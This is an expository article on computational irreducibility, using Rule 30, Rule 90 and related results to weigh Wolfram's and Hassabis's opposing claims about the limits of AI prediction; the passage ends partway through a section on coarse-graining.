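# Computational irreducibility and information-theoretic limits on what AI can predict and compute

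## The claim, and the ideas needed to judge it

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it step by step. The physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s. He has since argued that no AI system, however good, will be able to predict all of nature, because much of nature is irreducible. Other limits come from information theory, the mathematics of how much there is to know about something and how many symbols it takes to record it. A model of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information, and a record of the past may contain less information about the future than a forecaster needs. People use both kinds of limit to argue that there is a limit to what AI can do. Whether that follows, and where the limit would be, depends on details that short versions of the argument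 leave out.

### A process with no obvious shortcut

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells. At every step, the same fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each cell is white (0) or black (1), and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight next colours, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

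Wolfram describes Rule 30 in words on Wolfram Science, the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white, the cell takes the old colour of its left-hand neighbour. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Written out as a table:

| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

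The bottom line, read as the binary number 00011110, is 30, which is where the name comes from.

Now start with one black cell in an endless white row and apply the table three times.

```
row 0    0 0 0 1 0 0 0
row 1    0 0 1 1 1 0 0
row 2    0 1 1 0 0 1 0
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

For row 1, only the triples 001, 010 and 100 contain a black cell, and the table gives 1 (black) for each. For row 2 the triples from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. For row 3 they are 001, 011, 110, 100, 001, 010 and 100, which give 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1.

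Rule 254, by contrast, turns a cell black if any of the three old cells was black. From the same start it draws a solid black triangle. You can work out any cell without drawing the triangle, because a cell at distance *d* from the centre is black on row *n* exactly when *d* is no greater than *n*. Rule 30 has no obvious formula like that. Wolfram admits on Wolfram Science that he did not look carefully at an early picture of it, which ran to only 20 steps. He recognized its significance only years later, when he printed all 256 rules. He reports in *How Do Simple Programs Behave?* that after a million steps, many aspects of the pattern still seem perfectly random under standard statistical tests. Direct simulation can reach any row, but reaching row *n* takes about *n*² cell updates, or a trillion for row one million.

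### Irreducibility, and the principle behind it

Wolfram (1985) reached his definition through an argument about computers in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*. A physicist can always find out what a system will do by simulating every step. Much of theoretical physics is a search for shortcuts, such as the formula that gives an idealized planet's position on any date without tracing its orbit. Wolfram argued that such a shortcut needs a more sophisticated computation than the one the system performs. But the physicist's computer is a physical system too, and the only way to find out its future is to work through every step. Wolfram concluded that wherever a physical system can act as a computer, "No general predictive procedure is possible", which leaves only simulating the system or watching it.

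Wolfram's thesis, which he did not claim to have proved, was that computational irreducibility is common. His examples were some cellular automata, electric circuits, gases of hard spheres moving among obstacles, and networks of chemical reactions, all of which an engineer could in principle arrange into a universal computer (a machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program). Wolfram conceded that these arrangements were "arcane", and that hard problems would be rare if they arose only there. The paper's last sentence allows that simpler computations may still answer some questions about irreducible systems.

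In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram puts the claim more plainly, saying that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He also distinguishes irreducibility from chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system go wrong because nobody knows its starting state exactly, whereas a forecaster who knows Rule 30 and its starting row perfectly still seems to have to run the computation. The phrase "almost as many" is loose because it does not settle whether a method that halves the work counts as a shortcut, and later authors who wanted to prove irreducibility first had to make it more precise.

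Wolfram proposes the Principle of Computational Equivalence to explain why an ordinary natural system should be as hard to outrun as a computer. He calls it "a bold hypothesis" in *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*. It treats anything that follows definite rules as a computation, whether the rules come from a programmer or from the laws of nature. *A New Kind of Science* then states that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations "of equivalent sophistication". This combines two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that there is a highest level of computational power, which no physical process exceeds, and the existence of universal computers makes this fairly easy to accept. The stronger claim is that nearly everything that does not look simple reaches that level. The evidence for this is thinner, even for Wolfram's showpiece, Rule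 30. On Wolfram Science he writes only that he "strongly" suspects that its pattern contains essentially every possible computation.

Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that irreducibility follows from the Principle of Computational Equivalence. To find the outcome before the system reaches it, a predictor must, he writes, perform "more sophisticated computations than the system it is trying to predict", and under the principle no such computations exist.

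There is a gap in this, because a system can look complicated and still have a shortcut. Wolfram gives an example himself, a system whose successive rows are the decimal digits of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Someone who had only looked at the picture of these digits would have called the system irreducible. An automaton that doubles the number at each step needs about *n*² operations to reach row *n*, but a faster method skips most of the rows. To reach 2¹⁰, it writes 10 in binary as 1010, starts from 2, and for each later digit squares the current number, then doubles the result if the digit is 1. So 2 becomes 4, then 16 doubled to 32, then 1024. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram estimates that this method takes about *n*(log *n*)³ operations, which for row one million is a few billion instead of a trillion. He suspects that such cases are very rare, and he may be right.

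### Bits, programs and steps

Information theory and the theory of computation each supply a way to measure these things, and the rest of the subject leans on both.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Recording the colour of one cell takes one bit. Recording a row of 64 cells takes 64 bits, and there are 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) possible rows.

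Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, who introduced it in 1948, extends this to outcomes that are not equally likely. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and it gives the average number of bits per outcome that the best possible code needs over a long run. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most tosses come out as expected, and a long record of them will compress to a little under half its length. Entropy belongs to a source with probabilities. It has nothing to say about one particular string of digits taken alone.

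The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have a very small Kolmogorov complexity, since "print 0 a million times" is enough to produce them. The results of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this length as the ultimate compression of a sequence, but adds that it has little practical use because it is not computable, meaning that no procedure finds the shortest program for every string.

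Rule 30 shows how the two measures differ. A million rows of it contain long stretches that look like coin tosses, yet a few lines of code generate the whole thing, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long the program runs, and irreducibility is only about running time. A process with a very short description can therefore still take a huge amount of computation to follow.

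An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the rough limit of what is practical to compute. For an input of 100 symbols, an algorithm that takes *n*² steps needs ten thousand, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰. Wolfram noted in 1985 that different general-purpose computers seem to differ in speed only by polynomial factors, so whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time should not depend on which of them is used.

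Whether a simulation counts as efficient depends on how the size of the input is measured. Simulating Rule 30 for *n* steps takes time polynomial in *n*. But the question "what colour is the centre cell on row 1,000,000?" specifies the row in only 20 binary digits, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of digits. Wolfram's paper measures the input in digits, so it treats the simulation as exponentially long, although the same simulation is efficient when measured against the number of steps.

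Finally, a trained neural network is a function that combines input numbers with its stored parameters to produce output numbers. The parameters occupy finitely many bits, which limits the functions the network can represent. Wolfram tested a network of about 800,000 parameters on a cellular automaton 64 cells wide. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the network has 12.8 million bits of storage, so training can produce at most 2^12,800,000 different functions. A table that answered one arbitrary yes-or-no question about every possible row of 64 cells would need 2⁶⁴ bits, more than a trillion times the network's storage, so the network cannot represent almost all such tables. Rule 30's own table, however, takes only eight bits. The storage limit therefore matters for functions without any pattern, but whether it matters for the functions people care about is a separate question.

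### Wolfram's argument about AI

In his March 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram applied these ideas to the hope that AI will eventually answer every scientific question. By AI he mostly meant neural networks that learn from examples. His answer was "inevitably and firmly no", and he argued for it as follows.

1. Everything that happens is a computational process: a natural system computes its own behaviour.
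2. Anyone who wants to predict that behaviour, human or AI, has to compute as well.
3. By the Principle of Computational Equivalence, the predictor's computations are at most equal in sophistication to the system's.
4. So no predictor can systematically jump ahead of the system, and finding out what it will do takes an irreducible amount of work.
5. AI systems are predictors like any other, so AI cannot "solve" science.

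The claim that nature computes is an assumption about physics. The 1985 paper gave conditions under which a universal computer could simulate any physical system: space has a finite number of dimensions, each region holds a finite amount of information, and information travels at a finite rate. Many people would grant the assumption for the sake of argument. But even if a natural system and a computer are equally sophisticated, the computer may still be able to predict the system's outcome before the system reaches it. In Wolfram's sense, two computers are equally sophisticated if each can carry out the other's computations given enough time, regardless of speed. Two identical laptops can work out the digits of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, one by repeated doubling and the other by repeated squaring, and the second will finish long before the first. Prediction is ruled out only if the natural system already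 computes its outcome about as fast as any method could. That may well be true of a great many systems, but it is a separate claim about each one and does not follow from the general principle.

The word "systematically" also matters, because the argument is only against a method that works in every case. Wolfram says explicitly that a great deal remains predictable. Whenever a system is irreducible as a whole, he writes, it contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. In his view, science has always worked within these pockets, and AI is a new way of finding them.

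Rule 30 has a pocket along the left-hand edge of its pattern that one can find with pencil and paper. The outermost cell of each new row always has 001 above it, so it is black. The next cell has 01 followed by either colour above it, and the table gives black in both cases. From row 2 on, the third cell has 11 followed by either colour above it, which always gives white. The fourth has 10 followed by the previous row's fourth cell above it, and takes the opposite colour to that cell, so it is white on even rows and black on odd ones. We therefore know that row one million begins black, black, white, white, without performing the trillion updates needed to reach it. The repeating cycles get longer as one moves inward, and near the middle this kind of reasoning no longer works.

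The main question is how useful the pockets of reducibility are, and Wolfram is less firm about this than in his headline answer. He says it is not clear at the outset how significant they will be in the things people care about, or how good neural networks will be at finding them. In his own small experiments, networks did well where behaviour was simple and poorly where it was not. He adds that better engineering might change even his "big-picture" conclusions.

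### Hassabis's conjecture

Nine months later, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, made a claim that seems to conflict with this. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he conjectured that a classical learning algorithm can efficiently discover and model "any pattern that can be generated or found in nature". A classical algorithm is one that runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one.

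His evidence is that AI systems have found good answers in spaces far too large to search exhaustively. A typical protein has an estimated 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, and the board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions. DeepMind's programs first used a very large amount of computation to build a model, from roughly 170,000 known structures for proteins and from self-play for Go. They then used the model to search a small, promising part of the space in polynomial time.

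In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025, Hassabis explains why he expects natural systems to be learnable. Proteins, mountains and planetary orbits have all been through something like selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest", and whatever persists under selection has structure that a network can learn. He names as exceptions factorizing large numbers, which may have no pattern to learn, and chaotic systems, which could be difficult. His wording is softer in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*, a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). There he says that "maybe in the limit most natural systems" are open to simulation or learning, speaks of approximately optimal answers, and suspects that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions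 it can check in polynomial time, so he suspects that some problems have answers that are easy to check but that no fast method can find.

Hassabis and Wolfram contradict each other less than they seem to. When the podcast's host, Lex Fridman, raised cellular automata as a possible counterexample, Hassabis put them "right on the boundary" and said that one could run a forward simulation, which would probably be efficient enough. For Wolfram, having to run that simulation is exactly what makes a system irreducible. Rule 30 could fit both views, with no shortcut but a manageable *n*² updates.

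It also shows that a learner can discover a rule without knowing its consequences. The four rows above reveal seven of the eight entries in Rule 30's table, and the next row reveals the last one, 101. A learner that sees whole rows will therefore have the complete rule almost immediately, but will be no closer to knowing the colour of the centre cell on row one million.

Proteins seem to present a sharper conflict, because the 1985 paper lists a related problem as hard. Wolfram noted that finding the lowest-energy shape of a polymer is in general NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP. But he added that if a resting state takes a long computation to find, the physical process that leads to it must take correspondingly long. It follows that a state reached quickly in nature doesn't take a long computation to find, which supports Hassabis.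 Proteins in the body fold in milliseconds, so they are presumably not the hard instances. In his 2024 essay, Wolfram says that AlphaFold's network has found pockets of reducibility nobody knew about, and that it helps that biologists want the right general shape rather than the exact position of every atom. Hassabis sets the bar at an average error below one ångström, about the width of an atom. They agree that AlphaFold works but disagree about how far one can generalize from it.

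Wolfram and Hassabis come closest to contradicting each other on fluids. Wolfram cites turbulence as an example of irreducibility. Hassabis cites Veo, Google's video generator, which was trained on videos and "can model liquids quite well". But a generated splash can look convincing without correctly predicting where the drops will land, and neither man has said whether he means realistic appearance or accurate prediction.

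### Four blanks

A claim that AI can or cannot predict something has four blanks in it, and until someone fills them there is nothing to check.

The difficulty of a prediction depends on what is being predicted. In row one million of Rule 30, the first four cells can be worked out with a minute's thought, but the definition leaves open whether finding the centre cell requires the whole simulation.

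How hard the pattern is to predict depends on how precise the prediction must be. If the pattern's interior really does resemble coin tosses, then about half the cells in a long stretch of it are black, and a person can predict that proportion without computing the pattern. Knowing the proportion isn't enough to predict the color of each cell.

We need to specify what resources are available, including steps, memory, the number of processors that can work at once, and anything computed beforehand. Hassabis's "precompute" falls under the last of these. A stored table of the first million centre cells lets us answer any question about them instantly, but someone had to do the work of computing it, and it doesn't include row 1,000,001.

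It matters which cases a claim covers. A worst-case result, such as the polymer result, is a theorem about a problem's hardest inputs, and it may have little bearing on the inputs that occur in practice. Similarly, a claim about "any pattern in nature" differs from one about "most natural systems" because a single counterexample refutes only the first.

It is possible to fill in all four and get a theorem. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, start from an assumption close to Hassabis's, that nature is computationally bounded. An unknown process produces a sequence of *T* data points, which may depend on one another in any way at all, provided that some program could generate such sequences in a polynomial time *p*(*T*). The learner sees the points one by one and guesses a yes-or-no label for each. A fixed function, chosen in advance from a known class,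 determines the true labels. The class must have a finite VC dimension *d*, which is the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. (For the class "yes above some threshold, no below it", *d* is 1: one point can get either label, but of two points the lower can never be the only yes.)

Voitovych and colleagues prove that a single algorithm, without knowing the process, makes a number of mistakes that grows more slowly than *T*, so its error rate falls towards zero. How fast it falls depends on a version of the process's Kolmogorov complexity that also limits running time. The algorithm relies on a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits the labels seen so far.

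This result is surprisingly strong, but it does not affect Wolfram's claim, because the learner labels each point after seeing it and never has to predict the next one. Voitovych and colleagues remark that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, efficiently computable processes may not themselves be learnable, even though a learner can learn to predict labels for the points they generate.

| | Wolfram: AI cannot solve science | Hassabis: nature's patterns are learnable | Voitovych and colleagues: labels are learnable |
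|---|---|---|---|
| What is predicted | A system's full behaviour; pockets excepted | Any pattern generated or found in nature | A yes-or-no label for each point, once the point is visible |
| How accurately | In detail; "roughly right" may be feasible | Not stated in 2024; "approximately" in 2026 | Share of mistakes falls towards zero as *T* grows |
| With what resources | Much less computation than the system itself uses; no figure | Polynomial time, after a large precomputation of no stated size | Time polynomial in *T*ᵈ and *p*(*T*), plus the fitting subroutine |
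| For which cases | No general method; almost all systems that are not obviously simple | "Any" in 2024, "most" in 2026 | Every process that a program can sample in time *p*(*T*), and every labelling function in the class |

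## Checking whether the process has a shortcut

Rule 90 is a cellular automaton with a shortcut. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and its own old colour makes no difference. With black as 1 and white as 0, this is addition modulo 2: add the two neighbours and keep only whether the total is odd. From one black cell the rule gives these rows:

```
row 0            1
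row 1          1 0 1
row 2        1 0 0 0 1
row 3      1 0 1 0 1 0 1
row 4    1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Every second position is white. The other positions are Pascal's triangle with odd numbers as black cells and even numbers as white ones. For example, row 4 of Pascal's triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Only the end numbers are odd, and row 4 above is black only at its ends. The match is exact because each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it. So if *n* + *i* is even, the cell *i* places to the right of the centre on row *n* is the binomial coefficient C(*n*, *k*) modulo 2, with *k* = (*n* + *i*)/2.

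On row 1000 these coefficients have up to 300 digits, but we don't need to compute them. By Lucas's theorem, C(*n*, *k*) is odd exactly when *k*, written in binary, has no 1 in a place where *n* has a 0. The number 1000 is 1111101000 in binary. For the centre cell, *k* is 500, or 0111110100, which has a 1 in the sixth place from the left, where 1000 has a 0, so the cell is white. For the cell 24 places to the right, *k* is 512, or 1000000000. Its only 1 is in a place where 1000 also has a 1, so that cell is black. Each answer takes ten comparisons of digits, while the simulation takes about a million cell updates.

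This works because two steps of Rule 90 equal one step of the same rule with neighbours two places away. After two steps, a cell holds the sum of the old values two places to its left and right, plus twice its own old value, which vanishes modulo 2. By the same argument, four steps equal one step with neighbours four places away, and so on through the powers of two. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six jumps reach row 1000 from any starting row.

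If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, middle and right cells, Rule 30 is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* modulo 2. Wolfram (2019) points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that without the product *qr* this would be Rule 150, which has jumps like Rule 90's. With the product, the expression for two steps is longer than the one for one step, the one for four is longer still, and nobody has found a way to simplify them.

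A rule that contains a product can still have a formula. Rule 180 is *p* + *q*(1 − *r*) modulo 2, and *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) gives a formula for it that uses the same test on binary digits. The derivation follows the cells along diagonals, using starting rows that keep every second diagonal black. Along the other diagonals, *q* is then always 1, so the product reduces to 1 − *r* and only addition is left.

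Rule 30 has formulas of this kind too, near its right-hand edge. Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, shows that the eighth cell from that edge on row *n* is

C(*n* + 10, 14) + C(*n* + 1, 9) + C(*n*, 16) modulo 2

This takes three digit tests, and the colours repeat every 32 rows. One million is a multiple of 32, so the cell is white on row one million, as it is on row 0. But the centre cell of row *n* is the (*n* + 1)th from the edge, and the formulas get longer for cells farther from the edge. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) counts 105 binomial terms for the 20th cell, 3,979 for the 36th and 64,939 for the 44th, before any grouping of terms. Grouping shortens the formulas (it reduced the eighth cell's from seven terms to three), but the work of finding the terms and groups also counts when judging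 whether a formula is a shortcut.

### The Rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30, started from one black cell:

- Does the column never settle into a repeating cycle?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the *n*th cell take an amount of work at least proportional to *n*?

All three still seem to be open, with most of the progress on the first. Direct computation shows no repetition in the first billion rows. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that two columns cannot both become periodic, and the argument for neighbouring columns is short. Rule 30 can also be run sideways, because a cell's new colour, its old colour and its right-hand neighbour's old colour together determine the old colour of its left-hand neighbour. If two adjacent columns repeated from some row onwards, every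 column to their left would repeat from that row with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full period after that row, then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, so it cannot repeat in this way. The argument does not work for a single column, because running the rule sideways requires two adjacent columns.

*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) excludes the simplest kind of repetition, a column that settles permanently on one colour. If a column stayed black, the sideways rule would make the column to its left permanently white, so it is enough to exclude white. Condrey shows that a permanently white column requires infinitely many black cells to its left, which a pattern that started from finitely many black cells never has. The argument depends on details of Rule 30 and doesn't carry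 over to Rule 90, where starting with one black cell on each side of the centre keeps the centre white for ever.

The result comes from a single-author preprint, and a computer has checked only part of the argument. Condrey acknowledges that Jen's work had already excluded the permanently black column. The next case, a column that repeats every two rows, is open. The preprint is also the nearest thing to an AI-assisted advance on the prizes. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 helped with the drafting, the scripts and the search for references, while Condrey reports deriving and checking the proofs independently.

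There is good evidence, but no proof, that black and white cells are equally common in the column. The first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones, about 50,000 more than white. A billion fair coin tosses would typically give a difference of around 30,000, so this excess is unremarkable. If the whole starting row is random, each cell of the column is black with probability exactly one half, because *p* enters Rule 30 by plain addition, and adding a fair coin toss to anything modulo 2 gives a fair coin toss. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives this proof but warns that it does not apply to the column that grows from a single black cell, where nothing is random.

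Only the question about how much work it takes to compute a term is about irreducibility. The Thue–Morse sequence, in which the *n*th term is 1 if *n* has an odd number of 1s in binary and 0 otherwise, never repeats and contains equally many 0s and 1s, but you can find its billionth term by writing one billion in binary and counting the 1s. Rule 30's column could also turn out to be non-repeating and balanced and still have a formula.

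A large shortcut could exist even if the answer to the question about work is yes. Direct simulation takes about *n*² updates, while the question is only whether the work must grow at least as fast as *n*. A method that took *n*^1.5 steps would satisfy that condition and still be a thousand times faster than simulation at row one million. (Wolfram's formal version differs slightly from his wording. It requires that no program keep its work within a fixed multiple of *n*, so a program that took exactly *n* steps would refute it.) Wolfram knew of no method that takes *n* to any power below 2. He had also tried to train a neural network to compute the column faster, without success.

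I would not lean on this status for long. -- 

AI-assisted mathematics is moving so fast that a problem recently listed as open may now be solved. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a website partly about whether Rule 30's center column ever repeats, describes the answer as unproved.

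### What "no other way" means

Proving that a process is irreducible requires an exact definition of irreducibility. The definition can't simply require every program to go through all the earlier steps to reach step *n*, because a program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. That program never produces any of Rule 30's own earlier rows, but it isn't a shortcut. The definition also has to be about one program that works for every *n*, because for any single *n* the fastest program just prints a stored answer.

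Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, rejected several definitions of irreducibility before settling on one. A test based on the Kolmogorov complexity of row *n* was too weak, since a solid black triangle passes it. They also tried logical depth, roughly the time an object's shortest program takes to run. This cannot work for a column of single cells, because the programs "print black" and "print white" are both short and fast, and the hard part is knowing which one to run.

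Their final definition starts from a program that writes out steps 1, 2, 3 and so on in order until it reaches step *n*. Let *T*(*n*) be the time the fastest such program takes. Another program follows approximately the same path if it writes down data *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on in order, and one fixed conversion program can recover each step from that data. The conversion at step *i* must take a vanishingly small fraction of *T*(*i*)/*i*, the average time per step. A process is irreducible if every program that computes it correctly for all *n* follows approximately the same path.

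Zwirn and Delahaye use this to prove that an irreducible process has no faster method, apart from constant factors. Inserting the conversion after each *rᵢ* turns any correct program into a listing program and adds almost nothing to its running time. No listing program runs in less than *T*(*n*), so the original program doesn't either.

The 2011 definition works better for single cells than for whole rows. Just rewriting row *i* of Rule 30 takes about as long as an average step of the simulation, so under a strict reading, even the colour-swapping program follows a different path.

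A larger gap is that Zwirn and Delahaye do not show that any particular process meets their definition. They list candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the powers of 2 and the *n*th prime number. The last two do not belong on the list because they already had known shortcuts, which suggests that intuition is unreliable here. Repeated squaring computes a power of 2 without computing most of the smaller ones, and Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, makes the same point about powers of 3. For primes, mathematicians have had methods since the nineteenth century for counting those below a number without listing them all.

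Zwirn must also assume that each process has a fastest program, up to constant factors. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one, although the known examples are artificial. Irreducibility may also depend on how a problem is written. Zwirn cites work by Reisinger and colleagues, who took a game with an easy solution and restated it in an equivalent form that appears irreducible.

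Undecidability is a different property from irreducibility, though the two are easy to confuse. As Wolfram points out, no algorithm can always answer certain questions about a universal system's unlimited future, and people have proved this about particular automata. But undecidability has little to do with how much computation it takes to reach row *n*, which is always a finite amount. One could design a universal automaton that pauses for *k* steps after its *k*th useful step. Its long-run behavior would be undecidable, but a program that skipped the pauses would reach row one million after about 1,400 useful steps.

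### Proofs about other systems

The strongest results concern Rule 110. Its pattern contains structures that move and collide. In a proof published in 2004, Matthew Cook showed how to arrange them so that their collisions carry out any computation, which makes Rule 110 universal. But his construction was exponentially slow, so it left open whether the rule could compute anything efficiently.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed that slowdown in 2006 and proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. A P-complete problem is among the hardest in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Here the problem is to find the colour of a given cell after *n* steps from a given starting row. If many processors working at once could solve it very quickly for every starting row, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt that this is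 possible, though nobody has disproved it. The result concerns parallel speed and doesn't rule out a method that takes fewer than *n*² operations in total.

Zwirn and Delahaye use the time hierarchy theorem to prove unconditionally that some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps. The proof constructs a problem that involves running each program on its own text for a limited time and then giving the opposite answer. No program that keeps within the limit can solve this problem, because it would give the wrong answer when given its own text. It follows that nobody can greatly speed up a universal simulator across all the programs it might have to run. Wolfram's basic intuition is therefore right about some computations, which have no substantial shortcut.

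These results do not settle whether Rule 30's centre column has a shortcut. Nobody has shown that Rule 30 is universal, and Wolfram notes that it has no obvious modular parts like those in Rule 110, so a proof that builds computations from such parts looks unpromising. Even a proof of universality would show only that, for any given computation, some starting row makes Rule 30 perform it. The prize questions concern only the start from a single black cell, and a universal rule can behave trivially from a particular start. Rule 110, for example, stays white for ever if it starts from an all-white row. The time hierarchy theorem does not help either, because it proves that hard problems exist by constructing them and gives no way to tell whether a problem found elsewhere is hard.

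Wolfram concedes that lower bounds of this kind are very hard to prove, and that almost all explicit ones are weak. Often they show only that a program needs about log *n* steps to read the digits of *n*.

### The critics of computational equivalence

Without a proof for particular systems, the case for widespread irreducibility rests on the Principle of Computational Equivalence. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reviewed *A New Kind of Science* in 2002 and answered some of its questions about complexity with standard techniques from theoretical computer science. He also argued that Wolfram's deterministic model of quantum mechanics cannot agree with both special relativity and the correlations measured between entangled particles. That argument counts against Wolfram's physics more than against the principle, since an ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics, though very slowly.

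The slowness is the main difficulty, because Wolfram's notion of equivalence ignores speed. A quantum computer can compute exactly the same functions as a laptop, but the best known quantum method for factoring large numbers is far faster than the best known ordinary one.

Another objection is to the stronger half of the principle, that nearly every system that doesn't look simple reaches the highest level of computational power. Logicians have known since the 1950s that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem, and Klaus Sutner later constructed cellular automata at these intermediate levels. His automata are artificial, and Wolfram's wording, "almost all", allows for exceptions. But that wording also makes the principle hard to test, because there is no agreed way to count systems and no definition of "obviously simple". Without that definition, when someone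 finds a shortcut through a complicated-looking system, a defender can always say the system was simple.

In Wolfram's favour, the principle has led to predictions that came true. Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest rules, turned out to be universal, which few people would have guessed from its eight-entry table. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a certain very small Turing machine was universal. Within about four months, someone proved that it was, and Wolfram counts this as strong evidence for the principle. These cases suggest that universality is common among simple programs, but they provide little evidence about how often a faster method exists, and the argument about prediction depends on that.

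### Structure that statistical tests miss

Rule 30 itself turned out to be less opaque than it looked. In the 1980s Wolfram proposed using it as a cipher. The user would choose a secret starting row on a ring of *N* cells and take the centre column as a stream of random-looking bits. An attacker who had seen some of the bits would apparently have to try up to 2^*N* starting rows.

Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed in 1991 that the attacker can do much better, because Rule 30 can be run sideways. Anyone who knows the centre column and guesses the cells to its right can compute the neighbouring column, then work leftwards to recover the rest. The attacker therefore has to guess only about half the cells. Some guesses are also much more likely to succeed than others, which reduced the search enough for a personal computer to recover starting rows of a few hundred cells. Wolfram reports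 that the Wolfram Language used finite Rule 30 systems for its random numbers for many years without a valid complaint that they were not random. This is consistent with the attack, because a sequence can pass every ordinary statistical test and still have structure that helps someone who knows the rule. The attack does not predict the column any faster from a known start, so it does not answer the prize question about computational work.

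Hashlife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, exploits a different kind of structure, repetition. People use it mostly for the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a square grid. The program divides the grid into square blocks and stores what the middle of each block becomes some steps later. When the same block turns up again, anywhere in the grid and at any time, the program looks up the stored result. It combines results for small blocks into results for larger ones, which reach further ahead. On patterns with a lot of repetition, Hashlife can jump ahead by trillions of steps, even though the Game of Life is universal. On disordered patterns it finds few repeats and may be slower than plain simulation.

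Caching gives a small saving in Rule 30, though Wolfram expects little from it because all short blocks seem to occur about equally often. Fifteen neighbouring cells determine the middle five cells five steps later, so a table with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 entries replaces 25 cell updates with one look-up. For row one million, that turns a trillion updates into 40 billion look-ups. Larger tables save more, but their size grows exponentially with the width of the block, so the saving for row *n* grows only like (log *n*)². On a strict reading, the work already grows more slowly than *n*², but this is not the kind of shortcut Rule 90 has.

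If someone has a shortcut, the irreducibility argument fails for whatever that shortcut computes, however complicated the process looks. If nobody has one, the claim that an AI system could not find one is a conjecture, though a plausible one for Rule 30. How long simulation takes depends on how far ahead one needs to see. Wolfram's desktop computer found the first 100,000 cells of the centre column in under 0.4 seconds. If the time grows with the square of *n*, the same machine would need about 40 seconds for a million cells, a little over a year for a billion, and more than a million years for a trillion.

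## Checking whether a coarser answer is enough

Computing the trillionth cell of Rule 30's centre column would take more than a million years on Wolfram's desktop computer, but hardly anyone needs one particular cell. An engineer wants to know the temperature and pressure of the air in a room, not the position of every molecule. In coarse-graining, physicists replace groups of fine details with single summary values and track only those values. This saves work only if the later summaries can be calculated from the earlier ones, without going back to the details at every step.

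### Summaries that predict themselves

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, and at greater length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, turned that condition into an exact test for cellular automata. It works like this:

1. Cut the row into blocks of *N* neighbouring cells.
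2. Choose a projection, which assigns one summary colour to each pattern a block can have.
3. Run the original rule for *N* steps. What a block becomes depends only on its own old pattern and those of the two blocks beside it.
4. Check whether the three old summary colours always determine the new one. If they do, the summaries form a cellular automaton of their own.

In symbols, the projection *P* and the coarse rule *f*_B must satisfy

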